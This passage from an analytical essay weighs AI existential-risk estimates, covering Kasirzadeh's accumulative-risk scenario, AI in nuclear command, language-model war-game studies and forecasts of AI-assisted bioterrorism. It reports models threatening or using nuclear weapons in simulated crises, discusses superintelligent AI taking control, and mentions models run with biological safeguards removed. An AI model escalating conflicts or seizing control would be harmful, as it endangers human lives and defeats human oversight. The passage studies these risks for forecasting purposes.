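Kasirzadeh (2024) applies this systemic view to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually make society less resilient, until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

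Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Governments watch their citizens constantly, criminals take over household devices, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

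Decisive AI risk suits a table like Ord's because the catastrophe has one main cause, so an estimator can add it to the other rows with a small correction for overlap. Accumulative risk fits badly. Trust erodes by degrees, so nobody can give the probability of "erosion" without first choosing a threshold, which Kasirzadeh leaves to later work. The final shock also needn't come from AI. If a natural pandemic caused the collapse of a society that AI had weakened, one estimator might count the collapse under AI and another under pandemics. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes AI-made pathogens and large wars, so an estimator who puts it in the AI row has to leave it out of the others to avoid counting it twice.

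Ord's AI estimate probably leaves most of this out. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that a catastrophe is a single decisive event rather than "any combination of events that is bad in ...". A passage from *The Precipice*, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, does mention "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future". That slide is gradual, but it ends with AI in control, while Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse.

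The scenario shows how a collapse could happen, but Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

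### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a shared cause can matter even when it barely changes the total risk, and what happens when a disaster requires both AI and a pandemic. Suppose a world crisis, such as a great power war, has a 20% chance of happening and would make both AI and pandemic catastrophes six times as likely. Within each row of the table, the two catastrophes are otherwise independent.

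| | AI catastrophe | Pandemic catastrophe | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there is a crisis (20%) | 30% | 10% | 37% |
| If there is not (80%) | 5% | 1.67% | 6.6% |
| **Overall** | **10%** | **3.3%** | **12.7%** |

The separate estimates are still Ord's 10% and 3.3%, and the total is again only slightly below the 13.0% that independence would give, even though the dependence is substantial. Someone who learned that a pandemic catastrophe was going to happen should double their estimate for AI, from 10% to 20%, because a crisis would then seem much more likely.

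Preventing the crisis would cut the total from 12.7% to 6.6%, roughly half. Eliminating every pandemic catastrophe would cut it only to 10%. (This assumes that the crisis really causes the extra danger. If bad government causes both the crisis and the catastrophes, preventing the crisis might achieve very little.)

Now add a 1.5% chance of a disaster that needs both AI and a pandemic, and that overlaps with nothing already counted. The total rises to about 14.2%, which is more than the 13.3% that the two rows add to. For two rows, the general rule is:

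total = sum of the rows − overlap between them + disasters in neither row

Here that is 13.3 − 0.7 + 1.5, or 14.2 using unrounded figures. The sum is too low only when the disasters it leaves out are more likely than the overlap it counts twice. The overlap is small for risks of this size, so even a modest chance of a combined disaster makes the sum too low. The critics' case against the sum therefore depends on combined disasters, and shared causes alone can't support it.

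### The reply that systemic accounts yield no numbers

Defenders of separate estimates can reply that systemic accounts seldom produce a probability. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review lists interacting risks among the scenarios whose likelihood is hardest to estimate. Deogin admits that one approach, keeping the world within boundaries that seem safe, becomes "very problematic" for anyone who has to set priorities. The 1.5% in the example above is invented, and no one has a good way to estimate the real figure. Critics who can't say whether combined disasters add 0.01 percentage points or 5 have given no reason to change a total.

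But leaving combined disasters out of the table gives them a probability of zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. The existing rows aren't much better supported, since Beard, Rowe and Fox found that every source they reviewed on AI relied at least partly on opinion. An estimator can also break a systemic claim into conditional questions that are no stranger than the usual ones. The table above needs only five inputs: the chance of the crisis, and the chance of each catastrophe with and without it.

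Some decisions need less than that. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, judge an action by how much it lowers the probability of global catastrophe for each dollar spent:

cost-effectiveness = (probability without the action − probability with it) × severity ÷ cost

Baum and Barrett treat the severity as the same for every catastrophe, so it cancels when a planner compares two actions. They use the probability of catastrophe from any cause, so an action gets credit for all the risks it reduces. Food stockpiles and spare capacity in supply chains, for example, would help after a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact. Baum and Barrett argue that the relative size of these risks matters less when an action helps with all of them. A planner would still need rough figures to compare stockpiles with other ways of spending the money.

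That answer fails when an action lowers one risk and raises another. Baum and Barrett's main example is the decision to launch a superintelligent AI, which might take over with catastrophic results or help prevent other catastrophes. The choice depends on how dangerous the world would be without the AI, and they warn that such decisions are highly sensitive to the numbers. Someone who raised their estimate of pandemic risk from 3% to 10% might switch from waiting to launching, even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

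## Does AI raise or lower the risk of nuclear war and pandemics?

AI could make nuclear war and engineered pandemics more likely over the next few years and, if its development goes well, much less likely after that. Forecasters have estimated how much certain AI abilities would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, but nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for nuclear war.

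### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power deters attack if it could still strike back after a surprise first strike. Submarines and mobile launchers give it that ability because they are hard to find. AI could search satellite images and sonar recordings for them much faster than human analysts. A country that feared losing its hidden missiles might let junior commanders launch them, or might fire first in a crisis.

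An attacker would need to find almost all of them, though. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and its rival has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is only 36%, so the rival should still expect retaliation. But the threatened country can't see how well its rival's tracking works, and its leaders may act out of fear long before the tracking is that good.

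AI inside warning and command systems brings other dangers. The UN General Assembly warned in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) that AI could shorten the time leaders have to respond, mislead them with false outputs, and expose command systems to intrusion. During a crisis, a hacker might cause a disaster without launching a weapon, by faking a warning or cutting a communications link.

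Better warning systems could also prevent a war. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The system had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches. An AI system that compared satellite and radar data might catch such an error sooner and give leaders more time. But developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, and an officer with minutes to decide may find it hard to overrule a system that is usually right.

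The General Assembly also noted that AI could help verify disarmament. For example, software could compare satellite images of a missile base and flag changes since the last inspection. But a tool that counts an adversary's missiles for a treaty can also help target them.

Nobody can say whether AI has made nuclear war more likely, because there is no number for its overall effect. This uncertainty hardly matters for Ord's total existential risk, since his nuclear estimate is only 0.1%. It matters much more for global catastrophe. Superforecasters in the XPT put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, so if AI doubled that risk, the increase would be larger than their whole estimate for AI catastrophe.

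### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have tested how language models behave when they advise or play national leaders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to choose among five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state and the wording and gave each model every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

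In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. They often gave different answers to the same crisis prompt. All five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

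*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) got a very different result. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and 95% of the games included some use of tactical nuclear weapons. Full strategic nuclear war broke out three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and the simulation's random accidents raised it to all-out war.

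The studies' designs explain much of the gap. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios end after one answer, while Payne's models played for many turns against an opponent that was also trying to win. Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models without a deadline, mostly because it held back, but with one it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games. A model's behaviour depends so heavily on the set-up that neither the 2% nor the 95% is a good guide to a real crisis.

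Neither study estimates the probability of war, which would require knowing how often leaders consult such systems in a crisis and how often the advice changes what they do. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models', so their results can't show whether an AI adviser would be more dangerous than a human one. Their most useful finding for a government is probably the inconsistency of the models' advice, because an official who asks a model once won't know whether it would give the same advice again.

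### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision itself, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The US-Chinese wording is narrower because it doesn't mention the warnings and analysis that would inform a leader's decision, which is where AI is most likely to be used.

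All nine nuclear powers except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control, according to Jensen and colleagues. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, governments agreed on a declaration that included human control of nuclear weapons, but Fortune (2024) reported that it wasn't legally binding and that China didn't sign it.

The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept rules proposed by other countries. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems. It urged nuclear states to publish policies saying that AI would not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear state abstained or voted against it. The United States voted against it, according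 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Attempts to go further in 2026 have achieved little. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that the conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. Negotiators had already dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the passage in earlier drafts. Before Donald Trump met Xi that month, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two could reaffirm the 2024 statement, which it credited with showing that major powers could agree on the subject at all.

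None of these declarations is legally binding, and outsiders can't verify any of them. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no government will let a rival examine its command software, and a government that did could change the software after the inspection. Governments may also have a reason to break the promise. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans then have less power to call them off. The declarations are some evidence of what governments intend, but they don't justify lowering an estimate of nuclear risk very far.

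### Does AI help people cause epidemics?

The dispute about pandemics is mainly over how much AI would help someone who wanted to cause one. Besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to avoid getting caught. In 2024 the evidence favoured those who doubted that AI would help much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the available studies and concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk. In the two largest studies, with 45 and 100 participants, people who planned an attack with a language model did not do significantly better than people who had only the internet.

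Models then improved quickly. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting. Developers grew more worried, and OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices real help with known biological threats.

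An AI model's test score doesn't show whether a novice could use its help in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that modelled the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly gave them access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their biological safeguards switched off.

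Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is four people against five, so the trial can't rule out an effect in either direction. On one of the easier tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and people with AI tended to get further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

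This trial is the best evidence on novices, and it favours the sceptics, but it tested only models from mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones. The trial also doesn't cover people with training, who may be the first to gain a dangerous amount of help from AI. When Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists in 2026, those with AI wrote significantly better plans for a catastrophic biological scenario than those with only the internet, but the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable.

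### Forecasts with and without AI capabilities

The most direct estimates of how pandemic risk depends on AI come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 top generalist forecasters, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI had certain abilities. The experts' medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

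| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are measures by AI companies to stop users bypassing a model's restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they remove nearly 90% of the increase, but the experts' scenario also required leading models to be proprietary. Some developers publish capable models for anyone to download, and users can remove the restrictions from those models.

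Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. Working with the research group SecureBio, FRI found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Suppose an expert had given AI a 10% chance of matching them in time, and had put the risk at 1.5% if it did and 0.17% if it didn't. Those estimates average out, weighted by their chances, to about 0.3%, the figure in the table's first row. Now that AI has matched the virologists, that expert should raise the estimate to 1.5%.

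Later forecasters didn't change their estimates that much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results of the laboratory trial came out. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. They gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, which fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results. Their definition was also broader, since it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people.

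The two surveys asked different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the experts in the earlier one had imagined more than a high test score. They may have pictured AI that really helps in a laboratory, which the trial then did not find. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate rose only to 0.7%, presumably because an attacker needs more than skill.

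Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached a similar answer by a different method. Righetti estimated how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often a release would turn into an epidemic. Together, these estimates gave a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group. The chance rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus and also helps with planning the attack. Eleven reviewers gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, respectively. The ranges are very wide, and the one for Righetti's 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%. Righetti also worked on both the FRI study and the laboratory trial, so these sources are not fully independent.

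These estimates suggest that AI could multiply the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic by about two to seven, depending on what it can do. An estimator can't simply apply the same factor to Ord's 1 in 30. A global catastrophe in the XPT's sense would kill about 800 million people, or 8,000 times the threshold FRI used here. By helping amateurs, AI might cause many more small outbreaks but hardly any more civilisation-ending ones. If AI mainly helped a few skilled people make something far worse, the risk of a civilisation-ending outbreak could increase by a larger factor than the risk of a small one.

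### If aligned AI reduced the other risks

Advanced AI might eventually protect people from pandemics and war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a superintelligent AI that is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want, would be powerful enough to eliminate the remaining existential risks. If so, the later such a system arrives, the longer the world is exposed to those risks.

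How much danger a delay adds depends on the kind of risk. McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *state risks* and *step risks*. A state risk builds up as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, so each year with nuclear weapons adds another year's chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from going through a dangerous change once, such as building the first superintelligent AI. Waiting doesn't add to a step risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

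McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, state risks such as nuclear war and asteroids add only about 0.003 points a year, so waiting does far more good than harm. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry because they add up to about 8% this century, though McAleese leaves open whether that is reason enough. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is 0.08 points a year, still much less than one point. But the one point is a guess, and if safety research lowered the risk by only 0.05 points a year, hurrying would look better.

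McAleese counts engineered pandemics as a step risk, which seems doubtful because once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, one of them might do so in any year. The pandemic risk for a whole century then depends on when advanced AI arrives and how it turns out. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential pandemic is 0.05% a year without advanced AI.

| What happens | Pandemic risk over 100 years |
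|---|---|
| Advanced AI never arrives | 4.9% |
| Aligned AI ends the risk after 60 years | 3.0% |
| Aligned AI ends the risk after 20 years | 1.0% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe after 20 years | 1.0% |
| AI makes the yearly risk five times as high after 20 years | 19.0% |

In one of the two 1.0% rows, AI protects people from pandemics, while in the other it destroys humanity's potential before a pandemic can. Ord's definition counts only whichever catastrophe happens first. A low pandemic estimate could therefore come from someone very hopeful about AI or someone very afraid of it.

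A forecaster who thought all five rows equally likely would give a separate estimate of 5.8%. Two-thirds of that comes from the last row, so evidence about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders would change the estimate a lot. The same reasoning applies to nuclear war, with its own yearly rate.

There are good reasons to doubt that advanced AI would reduce the other risks so simply. An aligned system might be able to prevent a war, but only if governments let it, and a system that obeyed a single government might instead help that government win. The transition to advanced AI could also start a war, because a country that expected AI to give a rival a decisive lead might attack while it still had a chance. In Payne's games where one power was overtaking another, the models' arguments always favored acting before the balance shifted. This is weak evidence about human leaders, but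 international relations scholars have long worried that leaders might act from the same motive.

Defences against pandemics may also arrive too late. AI could design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them. An attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose AI made the yearly risk in the example five times as high from the start, and aligned AI eliminated that risk after 20 years. The pandemic risk over the century would be 4.9%, the same as if advanced AI had never arrived.
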